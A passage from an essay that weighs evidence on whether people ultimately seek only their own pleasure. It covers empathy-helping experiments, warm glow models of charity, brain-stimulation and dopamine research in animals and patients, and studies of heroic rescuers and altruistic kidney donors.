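In 1997 Cialdini and colleagues raised a different objection. They argued that people feel most empathy for those they are close to, and that closeness blurs the line between self and other. Someone who helps a sister may therefore be helping what feels like part of herself, which wouldn't be selfless. The researchers asked students to imagine a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative in trouble. They measured this blurring, which they called "oneness", partly by having the students choose among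 pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. Once they took oneness into account, empathic concern no longer predicted how much the students said they would help.

Batson's group responded the same year with experiments in which students heard about a stranger in need. Asking the students to imagine her feelings made them more empathic and more helpful, and greater oneness couldn't explain the effect. Cialdini's side replied that the help students could offer was superficial, and in 2002 Jon Maner and colleagues again found that empathic concern did little to predict helping once they accounted for oneness and sadness.

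People who report high empathy usually report high oneness too, which is a problem for both sides. When two imprecise measures overlap this much, small differences in their accuracy can determine which one appears to explain the helping.

The oneness objection threatens altruism much more than it threatens the world-directed view. Suppose a woman thinks of her sister as part of herself and wants her sister's fever to come down. Her wish may be self-interested in some extended sense, but it is about her sister's body, not her own future pleasure, and she could have it even if she would never learn how the illness ended. Cialdini's first explanation, that people help to cheer themselves up, was a version of A, but his oneness explanation is not.

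### Larger and more recent tests

Most of these experiments had 10 to 20 people per group and predate the practice of registering predictions in advance. *Digital Altruists* (McAuliffe et al., 2018) reports a large, preregistered online experiment in which participants heard from a person in distress and could write back to offer support. Empathic concern was the emotion they felt most strongly, and it predicted how supportive their replies were. Distress and oneness didn't, once the researchers controlled for empathic concern. That favours Batson over Cialdini, but writing a kind message is a much smaller sacrifice than taking a series of shocks. The experiment also gave people no way to get a selfish benefit without helping, so it replicates the link between empathy and helping but doesn't test whether the motive behind it is selfish.

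The same study found that asking people to imagine the other person's feelings hardly raised their empathy, while asking them to stay objective clearly lowered it. McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed this in a 2020 meta-analysis. So in many of Batson's later studies, the "high empathy" groups were probably responding much as people ordinarily do, and the "low empathy" groups were holding back. This makes the results more relevant to everyday life, but it also allows another interpretation, because an instruction to stay objective may suggest to participants that the experimenter doesn't expect them to get involved.

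### The result or the act of giving

Economists ask a related question about charity, which is whether donors care about what a charity achieves or about their own part in it. They write a donor's utility, a number that ranks the options in order of preference, as a function of three things:

U(x, G, g)

Here x is what donors spend on themselves, g is their own gift, and G is the total the charity receives, including g. A pure altruist cares about x and G, so it makes no difference to them who pays. The economist James Andreoni calls the private benefit of giving "warm glow". Someone who gives only for warm glow cares about x and g. Andreoni's impure altruist cares about all three.

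To see how these donors differ, take a common form of the function:

U = (1 − a − b) ln x + a ln G + b ln g

*a* is the weight on the charity's total, and *b* is the weight on the donor's own gift. Suppose Alice has $40, other people have given $10, and she is a pure altruist with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0. She does best when the charity's total is half of the $50 available, which is $25, so she gives $15. Walter also has $40 but gives only for warm glow, with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.375. He always gives 37.5% of what he has, which in this case is also $15.

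Now the charity receives one more dollar from someone else, either a stranger or the government, which takes the dollar from the donor in tax.

| | Gift at first | After a stranger gives $1 more | After a $1 tax goes to the charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (pure altruism) | $15.00 | $14.50 | $14.00 |
| Walter (warm glow) | $15.00 | $15.00 | $14.63 |

Alice sees the dollar of tax as part of her gift and cuts her voluntary giving by exactly a dollar, which economists call complete crowding out. Walter gets no glow from paying a tax, so he gives slightly less only because he is slightly poorer.

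Many experiments have measured crowding out, and their results range from none to complete. In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) point out that a donor's motives can't be inferred from a single measurement. When a charity has very little, another dollar does a lot of good, so an impure altruist behaves much like Alice. When the charity already has plenty, another dollar does less good but gives the same glow, so the same person behaves more like Walter. The researchers therefore measured crowding out at two levels of charity funding.

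Researchers matched each of 85 students with a different child whose home had suffered a serious fire. Each student made six decisions about how to divide $40 or $46 between herself and books for the child, which the Red Cross would deliver. A foundation also gave a fixed sum of between $4 and $34 for the books, and the students knew nobody else would buy the child any. The researchers carried out one of each student's six decisions, chosen at random. The students gave anonymously, and their gifts averaged $20.82.

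When the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10 and each student's own money fell by the same $6, students cut their gifts by 97 cents for each dollar the foundation added, almost exactly as Alice would. When the foundation's gift rose from $28 to $34, they cut them by 82 cents. Impure altruism predicts this difference, although the evidence for the difference is only moderately strong (p = 0.07).

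Students also cut their gifts when the foundation's extra money cost them nothing, by 64 cents per extra dollar at the low level and about 42 cents at the high level. Walter would not have cut his at all, so most of these students evidently cared how many books the child got.

Fitting the function to all the decisions gave a weight of 0.594 on the child's books and 0.021 on the student's own gift, so warm glow made up about 3% of the students' generosity. Of the 78 students whose choices allowed an individual estimate, 37 appeared to be pure altruists, 33 had both motives and eight gave only for warm glow. These labels depend on the form of the function and on six decisions per person, so they are less reliable than the averages.

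This is good evidence against the idea that people give just to feel generous, but it doesn't refute A. In economics, "pure altruism" means only that donors' choices depend on the total, whatever their reason for caring about it. A student might want the child to have books for the child's sake, or because she will enjoy picturing the child with them. With either motive, she would give less when the foundation gave more.

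Guilt can also motivate people on either side of the economists' distinction. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues mention donors who feel guilty unless they give a certain share of their income. Such donors would behave like Walter, and the experiment suggests that few of the students were like this. But a student who felt guilty at the thought of a child with nothing to read, and relieved once the foundation had provided enough, would behave exactly like Alice.

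### A gift that changes nothing

In *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, Crumpler and Grossman took the opposite approach and removed every reason to give except warm glow. Each participant chose a charity to receive $10 from the experimenter, then got $10 of their own to keep or pass on to the charity. For every dollar a participant gave, the experimenter gave a dollar less. The charity would therefore receive $10 whatever the participant did, so Alice would keep all her money.

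Of the 102 participants who clearly understood the rules, 57% gave something, and the average gift was about a fifth of their money. Some of this giving may still have come from confusion, since the only possible mistake was to give. In the first two sessions, 77% gave, compared with 51% in later sessions, where participants had to answer two questions about the rules just before deciding. Donors in the first two sessions could also have their names sent to the charity, which may explain part of the difference.

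The result is hard to reconcile with the tiny warm glow in the study of children's books. Under that study's weights, a donor whose gift couldn't change the charity's total would give about 5% of her money (0.021/0.406), but Crumpler and Grossman's participants gave four times as much.

Generosity towards the experimenter could explain the gap. As Crumpler and Grossman acknowledge, every dollar that a participant gave saved the experimenter a dollar. *An Experimental Investigation of Intrinsic Motivations for Giving* (2011) repeated their design and added a treatment in which people could give money to the experimenters. In the version published in 2014, gifts to the experimenters did not differ significantly from gifts to a charity whose total was fixed. Much of the apparent warm glow may therefore have been kindness to the experimenters, or participants doing what they guessed the experimenters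 wanted.

Where warm glow exists, it seems to level off quickly as gifts get larger. Carpenter (2018), in *The Shape of Warm Glow*, studied a real fundraiser and found that, among donors who named warm glow as their main reason for giving, larger gifts brought more glow, but each increase in size added less. Someone who gave only for the glow would do best with modest gifts, so warm glow explains small donations better than very large ones.

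Warm glow isn't always a case of A, either. A participant may believe that she ought to pay for her chosen charity herself instead of letting someone else pay in her name. Her gift changes who bears the cost, which is a fact about the world. An experiment with a fixed donation can't show whether she wanted to bear the cost herself or wanted the feeling that came with it, because it doesn't separate the two.

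### Learning to spare someone else pain

In all these experiments, people know what their choices will do. Other researchers have studied how people learn by trial and error which choices help someone else. If people care about another person's outcomes for their own sake, they should be able to learn from those outcomes much as they learn from their own.

In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020), 36 people each made 272 choices, some to spare themselves electric shocks and some to spare a stranger. At the end, whoever the shocks were meant for received a tenth of the total. The participants played a two-stage game like those Gijsen and colleagues reanalysed. Each of the two pictures in the first stage led to its usual coloured zone about 70% of the time and otherwise to the other zone.

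This set-up separates habit from planning. Suppose the left picture usually leads to the blue zone, but this time it leads to the yellow zone, where a shock follows. A learner acting from habit will avoid the left picture next time, but a planner will choose it again, because the right picture usually leads to yellow. People did some of each. They relied more on habit when the shocks were for the stranger, as shown by their being more likely to switch pictures after the stranger had been hurt. They planned about as much for the stranger as for themselves. If they hadn't cared about the stranger, they should have reacted less to the stranger's shocks than to their own.

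In a 2020 study, Lukas Lengersdorff and colleagues had 96 men learn which of two options was less likely to cause pain, either to themselves or to another person. The men made better choices for the other person than for themselves. The researchers concluded that the men were more sensitive to the difference in value between the options when choosing for the other person. This increase in sensitivity was larger in men with more empathic personalities.

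The result may not extend beyond pain. Earlier studies found that people learn faster when winning money for themselves than for others. Concern for others' winnings also seems to develop slowly. In *Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning*, adolescents learned which picture usually won points for themselves, for a stranger who couldn't return the favour, or for no one. Older participants did better than younger ones only when playing for the stranger.

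People also weigh a stranger's pain heavily when they know the outcomes in advance. In *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, participants imagined trading money for electric shocks. They gave up money to reduce the number of shocks in 46% of choices when the shocks were for a stranger, and in 37% when the shocks were for themselves. Since they gave up money more often for the stranger, they couldn't have valued the stranger's comfort only as a lesser substitute for their own.

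Learning experiments show that another person's pain can act as a punishment in the learner's own brain. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory of desire, this is close to saying that people want the other person not to suffer. Those who think people value only the reward they expect would say it shows only that hurting a stranger is unpleasant and that people learn to avoid the unpleasantness. Greater reliance on habit doesn't help to choose between these readings, since habits reveal little about what people ultimately want.

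Guilt is an especially good rival explanation for the finding that people protect strangers better than themselves. A participant who picks the wrong option for a stranger is to blame for the stranger's shock, and that blame may feel worse than being shocked. If it does, someone who wanted only to feel good would also try harder for the stranger. Batson's participants could fail a test that most people failed without thinking less of themselves, but in the learning experiments, every shock to the stranger followed from a choice the participant had just made.

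## Experiments on the brain's reward system

No experiment on helping removed every feeling that might reward the helper. With electrodes in the brain, researchers can instead supply reward without any of the events that normally produce it. They can then see what an animal or a person will do to get it, and ask the person how it feels.

### Rats with electrodes

In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds put a rat in an open field and sent brief pulses of current into its brain. The rat kept returning to where it had received the last pulse, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). Olds and Milner reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954) that rats would press a lever repeatedly to deliver the current themselves. An early survey of 76 brain sites found 36 where rats did this and 11 where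 they avoided the current.

Rats will work extremely hard to stimulate the medial forebrain bundle, a bundle of nerve fibres in the brain. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022) reports that they run uphill over hurdles or endure shocks to their feet to do so, and that some press a lever for 24 hours or more until they collapse from exhaustion. It also includes an unpublished story about macaques that gripped the stimulation switch so hard that a mechanic had to pull it away with the motor from an aeroplane's landing gear.

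People soon called these sites "pleasure centres", although a rat's pressing shows only that the current makes it press again, and rats can't report how it feels.

### What patients did and said

Starting in 1950, the psychiatrist Robert Heath of Tulane University implanted electrodes in the brains of psychiatric patients. His most famous patient, known as B-19, was a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and depression, whose homosexuality Heath was trying to "cure". Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's 1972 account of giving B-19 a button that stimulated his septal region, an area deep in the brain. B-19 pressed it 1,200 times in one three-hour period, and 1,500 and 900 times on other occasions. He protested whenever the researchers took it away. He reported sexual arousal and "feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth".

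Popular accounts such as BLTC's *Dr Robert Heath* go further, repeating a line about B-19's "almost overwhelming euphoria and elation", which is the researchers' description rather than B-19's own. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge doubts that B-19 felt much pleasure, since the reports never quote him as saying that the current felt nice. The current also made him want sex more and never replaced it. Berridge may be too sceptical, because Heath did list pleasure among the feelings B-19 reported. But the neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of lacking controls and "reading what he wanted into the data", so the list isn't strong evidence either.

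In *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, José Delgado, another pioneer of brain implants, describes a clearer case, that of a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator for 17 weeks. The button he pressed most made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm. He never reached one, and often felt impatient and anxious. Heath concluded in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

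Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, describe a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain and found that it also gave her erotic sensations. According to the passages in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she came to use it all day at times, neglecting her hygiene and family, although it disturbed her heartbeat and never brought her to orgasm. The erotic feelings often came with underlying anxiety and extreme thirst. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back.

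*The Psychologist* describes a patient in whom brain stimulation produced feelings of bliss. But the woman with the thalamic electrode kept pressing through anxiety and thirst, so how often people press is a poor measure of how much pleasure they get.

Her case doesn't clearly support claim A, that people ultimately aim only at their own future pleasure or reward. She neglected her family once she could trigger reward directly, but she hadn't sought out the electrode to do that. Her experience is closer to Byrnes's example of the agent that wanted a drug only after someone had slipped it a dose. Her pleas to her family also suggest that she still wanted other things, but that her wish to press was stronger.

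### What dopamine neurons signal

Much of the brain's reward system depends on dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons release. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded these neurons in monkeys given drops of juice. At first the neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a cue, such as a light, came before the juice, the neurons fired at the cue instead of the juice. If the juice then didn't arrive, their firing dipped at the moment it was due.

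In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the reward prediction error behaves in the same way. If the juice is worth 10 and we ignore the discount on future reward, the unexpected cue raises the monkey's expectation from 0 to 10, an error of 10. When the juice arrives, the monkey gets the 10 it expected, so the error is 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is −10.

These recordings count against the idea that dopamine is the brain's pleasure chemical. A monkey presumably still enjoys juice it expects, but the juice no longer triggers a dopamine burst. The recordings also create a problem for the version of A about the reward signal, if that signal is the dopamine burst. Someone whose life was full of good things, all of them expected, would get hardly any bursts, so a person who ultimately wanted bursts would seek pleasant surprises rather than a pleasant life.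 A defender of A would have to choose a different signal, such as the reward that the brain compares with its expectation.

The prediction-error theory is still the leading account of these neurons, although researchers dispute its details. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that dopamine instead helps animals work out which earlier events cause a reward. Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues tested this proposal in 2025 by giving mice extra rewards between trials. The dopamine response to the original cue shrank when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when a separate cue came before them. Unlike the rival model, a prediction-error model could explain both results. Also in 2025, Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues found that dopamine in one part of the mouse brain signals unexpected actions rather than unexpected rewards, which could help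 mice form habits through repetition alone.

Dopamine bursts don't explain all learning about rewards, since mice that can't make dopamine still learn some things about them. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* links the signal to learning from past rewards rather than to planning, so even a perfect theory of dopamine bursts would leave much of what people want unexplained.

### Wanting and liking

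Berridge argues that dopamine produces "wanting", which is separate from "liking". "Liking" is the pleasure of a reward. Berridge's group measures it in rats by their reactions to tastes. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws at a sweet taste, and gape at a disgusting one. "Wanting" is the pull of a reward or of a cue for it, as when the smell of food makes someone suddenly hungry.

"Wanting" in this sense is narrower than the ordinary word. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* notes that Berridge and Terry Robinson use the quotation marks for cue-triggered urges and omit them for desires with a goal that a person could state. A mother's wish for her son to be safe is an ordinary desire, though the sight of his empty bed may also trigger an urge to phone him.

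Human studies support the separation between wanting and liking. Berridge's *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) reports that L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine in the brain, doesn't make ordinary people report more pleasure. When people take amphetamine, the size of their dopamine surge correlates with how much more of the drug they want, but only weakly, if at all, with how much they like it.

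If people can act on "wanting" without "liking", the pleasure they feel when choosing doesn't explain everything they do. That is a problem for claim B, that people choose whatever is most pleasant to think about now, and so for Carruthers, who thinks pleasure and displeasure lie behind all intuitive decisions. It is also a problem for claim A if the urge can arise without any expectation of pleasure. Two experiments on rats tested how far wanting can be separated from pleasure.

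### The salt lever

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught 12 rats that a metal lever signalled a squirt of salt water into the mouth. The water was about three times as salty as the sea, and the rats gaped in disgust. They soon learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever signalled sugar water, and the rats approached that lever and nibbled it.

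After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a condition the rats had never experienced. The next day the salt lever appeared again, without salt water. The rats went to it at once, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. They showed no extra interest in the sugar lever, or in a third lever that had never signalled anything. Some days later, when the rats had enough salt again, they were much less attracted to the salt lever.

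The rats can't have been pursuing a remembered pleasure, because that salt water had never given them any. They also hadn't learned from reward that the lever was good. The coffee-maker's learning rule changes a value only after a new experience, so it would have kept the lever's value negative until the rats tasted the salt again. The result is also a counterexample to the simplest form of claim C, that past reward formed people's desires. The rats' desire for the salt water presumably came from evolution, since no past reward had formed it.

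Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a model in which the body's current state adjusts what the animal has learned:

V = r + ln κ + γV′

Here r is the learned value of the salt, κ measures the effect of the body's state, and γV′ is the discounted value of what comes next. Suppose r is −3 and nothing else follows. When the rat has enough salt, κ is 1 and ln κ is 0, so the lever is worth −3. If a lack of salt raises κ to 100, ln κ is 4.6 and the lever is worth 1.6. But κ must apply only to salt, or the sugar lever would also have become more attractive. *Reward Bases* (2024) proposes instead that the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward and weights them by current need.

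The brain's reward signal also changes with need. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, researchers gave rats salt water. Dopamine neurons fired less than usual in rats that had enough salt, but in rats that lacked it, the same taste produced larger peaks in firing than sugar had.

A defender of A could reply that the rats were pursuing an expected pleasure. They remembered what salt tasted like, and their brains may have predicted that it would now taste good. Robinson and Berridge describe a similar process, in which the brain evaluates a remembered taste afresh. More than 80% of the rats also showed "liking" reactions to the lever before they tasted salt again. So the experiment is strong evidence that the rats weren't pursuing a remembered pleasure, but weaker evidence that they weren't pursuing an expected one.

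Animals don't always adjust so quickly. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes rats that could press a lever for sugar water or pull a chain for food pellets. When thirsty, they favoured the lever only if they had drunk sugar water while thirsty before. In other experiments, rats didn't work for salt until they had tasted it while salt-deprived. A visible cue may trigger an urge directly, while choosing an action may depend on what the rat already knows about its results.

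### The rod that gave shocks

Expected pleasure less easily explains an experiment by Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*. They used a virus to make neurons respond to laser light in part of the amygdala, a brain region that helps to give things emotional significance. They then put each rat in a chamber with an electrified rod. The laser switched on whenever the rat came within two centimetres of the rod.

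Control rats, whose neurons didn't respond to the light, touched the rod once or twice and then kept away, often kicking bedding over it. The stimulated rats took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched at each shock but came back within seconds or minutes. About two-thirds of them nibbled or chewed the rod, which gave them shocks in the mouth. When the researchers blocked the way with a barrier, all five rats they tested climbed over it. Stimulated rats also worked to hear a sound they associated with the shocks.

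The laser's reward alone doesn't seem to explain why the rats touched the shock rod. Stimulating the same region can be rewarding by itself, since rats in *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption* (2024) licked an empty bottle to get it. But most of Warlow's rats didn't work for the laser when they could earn it without a shock. When Nguyen and Berridge repeated the experiment in *Wanting what hurts* (2025), 11 of 35 stimulated rats never worked for the laser alone, yet these rats took almost as many shocks as the others. Any rat could also have got the laser without a shock by sitting close to the rod without touching it, but none did. A similar rod that gave the laser but no shocks didn't especially attract them.

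The rats seem to have learned that the rod hurt, because when the researchers turned the laser off in the 2025 experiment, shocks fell from about 14 a session to two or three. The stimulation may have dulled the pain, but the rats kept flinching, and in a separate test the same kind of stimulation made them freeze for longer at a sound that warned of a shock.

The rats had felt the shocks and still returned, so it is very unlikely that they were going back for a pleasure they remembered, and it is hard to see what pleasure they could have expected. A defender of A could still argue that hovering near the rod felt good in some way the researchers didn't detect. Nothing in the rats' behaviour suggests this, but it would be difficult to rule out in an animal that can't report its feelings.

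Neither experiment supports the world-directed view. A rat that lacks salt wants something for its own body, and nothing suggests it cares about anything beyond its own experience. The rats at the rod may not even have wanted the shocks. Warlow and colleagues saw some of them hold back a paw as if to avoid a shock, before getting too close again, and concluded that "wanting what hurts" may not be the same as wanting to be hurt. The rats' attraction to the rod resembles the urge of Quinn's man who turns on every radio he finds. It moves them, but they don't seem to be trying to bring about any outcome.

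The experiments undermine one argument for A, which is that a woman who gives her coat to a stranger must be pursuing pleasure because every action has to come from the pursuit of pleasure. Rats can apparently be drawn to something without pursuing pleasure, so we need some other reason to think that she is. The best evidence that this happens in people would be someone who sincerely reports wanting a drug while expecting no pleasure or relief from it. Berridge thinks that some addicts are like this. They would be exceptions to A if this kind of urge counts as an ultimate desire, but we would learn little from them about parents and children.

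### Sweet water, company and cocaine

Animals that find a direct route to reward don't always give up everything else for it, though stories about electrodes and addiction can suggest that they do. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats a choice between two levers. One delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day the rats could try both levers twice and then made eight choices, ten minutes apart. 94% of the rats preferred the sweet water.

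Raising the dose of cocaine to six times the original didn't reverse the preference for sweet water, and neither did delaying the sweet water by up to 18 seconds. Lenoir and colleagues also tested 11 rats that had been given access to cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks and had more than tripled their intake. None preferred cocaine when sweet water was available.

Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010), in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, measured how strongly rats preferred sweet water to cocaine. Rats became indifferent when sweet water took about eight times as many lever presses as cocaine. When it took 16 times as many, 10 of 11 rats switched to cocaine. Looking back over five years of experiments, the researchers found that fewer than 15% of rats preferred cocaine, even after the heaviest use.

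But when only one reward was available at a time, the same rats worked harder for cocaine than for sweet water. Cocaine is a stimulant, and as it built up in their bodies, it made them press the lever more. With a ten-minute break after each dose, the difference disappeared. So how hard an animal works for a reward can be a misleading sign of what it prefers, which is another reason to interpret Olds and Milner's results cautiously.

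Whether rats prefer a drug to another reward depends on the conditions. The five control rats in Warlow's experiment chose about equally between cocaine and sugar. In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between a drug (methamphetamine or heroin) and a short time with another rat. The rats strongly preferred company, even if they had shown signs of addiction. More of them took the drug when the researchers made them wait for company or shocked them for choosing it.

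Nobody has run quite the same experiment on people, but some figures are comparable. In a large American survey from the early 1990s, about 17% of those who had ever used cocaine had become dependent on it. Dependent users also respond to alternative rewards. In 1994 Stephen Higgins and colleagues reported a trial with 40 people in treatment for cocaine dependence. Half could earn vouchers for goods by giving urine samples free of cocaine. In this group, 75% completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40% of the others. They also stayed off cocaine for an average of 11.7 weeks in a row, compared with 6.0 for the others.

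In Byrnes's worked example, a single dose made the agent prefer a drug to a friend's safety. These results suggest that real drugs usually displace other preferences less easily, at least when another good option is available. This makes it seem less likely that everyone would pursue the reward signal once they had tried it. But the results don't show whether the chosen option was valued for itself, since a rat that chooses company over heroin may enjoy company more.

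### The brain during a gift

In 2007 William Harbaugh, Ulrich Mayr and Daniel Burghart scanned the brains of 19 women as money moved between the women and a food bank. Each woman started with $100. Some transfers were compulsory, like a tax, and she could accept or refuse the others.

Activity in reward areas, including the nucleus accumbens, rose both when a woman received money and when a compulsory transfer gave money to the food bank. She hadn't chosen to give in the second case, so pride in her generosity can't explain that response, which looks more like the concern of Alice, who cared only about the charity's total. Activity was greater when the transfer was voluntary, which suggests some of Walter's warm glow, although people may also just like having a choice. Women whose reward areas responded more to the food bank's gains than to their own gave voluntarily nearly twice as often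 as the others.

Activity in the nucleus accumbens when people give is uncertain evidence that giving feels good. A scanner measures changes in blood flow, and activity in this region can accompany "wanting" as well as "liking". News reports of such findings often say that giving feels good, and some readers go further and conclude that people give for the feeling.

Activity in a woman's reward areas when she gives to a food bank does not show that she gives for the sake of reward. On the reward-only view, she gives to bring about that activity, or the pleasure that comes with it. On the world-directed view, the activity is part of how her brain represents the food bank's gain as worth having. Both views predict that reward areas will respond to the gift, and that women with a stronger response will give more.

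Even an experiment that changed this brain activity directly might not show which explanation is right. If a drug reduced activity in a donor's reward areas and she stopped giving, the drug might have removed the reward she was after, or her ability to see the gift as worthwhile.

A brain scan would be more useful if the donor had to choose between a real donation to the food bank that she would later believe had failed and a false receipt that she would later believe. If her reward areas responded more to the real donation while she was deciding, and she chose it, their activity would be tracking what would happen to the food bank rather than how she expected to feel.

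## Self-sacrifice outside the laboratory and how it is explained

In most experiments on helping, people give up a few dollars or take some electric shocks, and they can look forward to feeling good afterwards. Someone who expects to die for another person can't look forward to that, unless they believe in an afterlife. Such sacrifices should be especially hard to reconcile with claim A, that people ultimately aim only at their own future pleasure or reward.

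### Rescuers who risk their lives

The Carnegie Hero Fund Commission gives medals to civilians in the United States and Canada who risk their lives to save someone they have no duty to protect. According to *Psychopathy to Altruism*, 12 of the 94 people who received the medal in 2016 died in the attempt. Another medallist, 10-year-old Kiera Larsen, saved a two-year-old from a car but was struck and killed by it.

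In *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, Rand and Epstein (2014) collected statements in which 51 medallists told reporters why they had acted. Online participants rated the statements on a scale from 1 (fast and intuitive) to 7 (slow and reasoned). Participants also rated other people's descriptions of decisions made by intuition or by careful reasoning. The medallists' statements averaged 2.6, compared with 2.8 for the intuitive decisions and 6.2 for the reasoned ones.

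Most of the rescuers seem to have had time to think. When another 106 people estimated how long each rescuer could have waited, the typical estimate was at least a minute in 36 of the 51 cases. Rescuers who had more time didn't describe their decisions as more reasoned.

Few of the rescuers, then, seem to have compared how they would feel if they helped with how they would feel if they didn't. This is only weak evidence against A, because people can pursue a reward without thinking about it, as a smoker does when reaching for a cigarette. A rescuer might want to escape the horror of watching someone drown or to avoid years of guilt.

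Suppose a man who wants only pleasure has 1,000 units of it ahead of him, and a rescue carries a 10% risk of death. Attempting the rescue would lose him 100 units on average, so he would do it only if he expected guilt over refusing to take away more than 100 units, or a tenth of the pleasure left in his life. Guilt might seem that bad to him, especially since people tend to overestimate how long bad feelings last. If the risk were 90%, he would have to expect guilt to take away more than nine-tenths of that pleasure. The view that people want only pleasure therefore has more trouble explaining rescuers who think they will probably die than those who think they will probably live.

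Some rescuers do recognise the danger. At 60, Kermit Kubitz fought a man who had stabbed a girl in a bakery, and he remembered thinking "this guy could kill me, too". But we can't tell from the interviews how likely most medallists thought they were to die, and the interviews exclude everyone who died. Rescuers may also misremember such frightening events, and some may say they acted without thinking because it sounds modest.

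### Kidneys for strangers

People who give a kidney to a stranger have more time to think, because doctors screen them extensively before the operation. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat* reports an estimate that more than 1,000 people in the United Kingdom and about 4,000 in the United States made such a donation between 2001 and 2022. Donors are not paid and are in pain after the surgery. They can't count on admiration, because other people often react with scepticism or even derision, according to *Is costly punishment altruistic?*. *Ethical Issues in Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* notes that donation to strangers in Italy is strictly anonymous, so donors there can't count on gratitude either.

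Donors typically say that their main reason is the recipient's well-being. To look for other evidence of this motive, Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (*Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns*, 2023) compared 347 people who had made unusual sacrifices with 207 who hadn't. The first group included heroic rescuers, aid workers, and donors of kidneys, livers and bone marrow.

Rescuers, aid workers and kidney donors reported less personal distress in emergencies than the comparison group. That counts against the idea that they help to relieve their own distress, since people who help in order to do that should tend to feel a lot of it. It isn't conclusive, because people who are easily distressed may also be more likely to freeze or run away.

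The researchers also measured how much money people would give up for others. Participants imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them, with a best friend or close relative at number 1 and someone whose name they might not know at number 100. The amount people will give up usually falls along the list roughly as follows:

v = V/(1 + kN)

Here v is the amount a person would give up for whoever is at position N, V is the amount before any discount for distance, and k sets how quickly generosity falls with distance. Among people who had given a kidney to a stranger, k was about a quarter of the comparison group's. If V is $85, an ordinary person with a k of 0.05 would give up about $14 for the person at position 100, while a kidney donor with a k of 0.0125 would give up about $38. Rescuers and marrow donors didn't clearly differ from the comparison group on this test.

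Cialdini suggested that people we are close to feel like part of our own self. An earlier study by Vekaria, Marsh and others makes it unlikely that donors feel this way about strangers. The study compared 21 donors with 39 other people (Georgetown University, 2017). Kalenscher (2017), commenting on it, points out that donors felt just as distant from strangers as the other people did, but valued strangers' welfare more.

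Pride is harder to rule out. *Living Kidney Donation* reports that many donors feel good about donating and have higher self-esteem afterwards. *Psychological Impact of Living Kidney Donation*, a review covering 2,732 living donors, found that regret was rare and that quality of life stayed the same or improved. Someone who had read these findings might give a kidney to feel better, so a donation is weaker evidence against A than the sacrifice suggests. Still, donors benefited most when their recipients were doing well. They may have been pleased because they got what they wanted, a healthy recipient, as Butler's argument would lead us to expect.

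Guilt seems a less likely motive, because hardly anyone blames people for keeping both kidneys. But *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* found that donors believe more strongly than others in helping people impartially. Someone with such demanding standards might feel guilty about keeping a spare kidney. Other donors have religious reasons and may hope for a reward after death.

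To help separate these motives, researchers could ask donors just before the operation how they would feel if doctors found another suitable kidney for the same patient. A donor who wanted to be the patient's saviour would be disappointed, whereas one who wanted the patient to live should be relieved. To test A itself, researchers would also have to ask donors how happy they expected to be with and without the operation.

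### Dying for a group

Soldiers, martyrs and suicide bombers sometimes die for people they aren't related to. *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* attributes this to "identity fusion", a visceral sense of oneness with a group. Its studies of military veterans, football fans, members of American student fraternities and others found that going through painful experiences together produces fusion, which makes people more willing to fight and die for the group.

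Researchers often measure fusion with overlapping circles, as Cialdini and his colleagues did with oneness. *Shared Negative Experiences Lead to Identity Fusion via Personal Reflection* observes that fusion makes helping the group harder to distinguish from helping oneself. *The evolution of strongly-held group identities through agent-based cooperation* adds that a fused person's acts can benefit the group while that person remains focused on themselves.

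As with oneness, a soldier's sacrifice is harder to call altruistic if the regiment he dies for feels like part of himself. But he still gives up all his future pleasure, so his sacrifice doesn't support the view that people value only the reward they expect.

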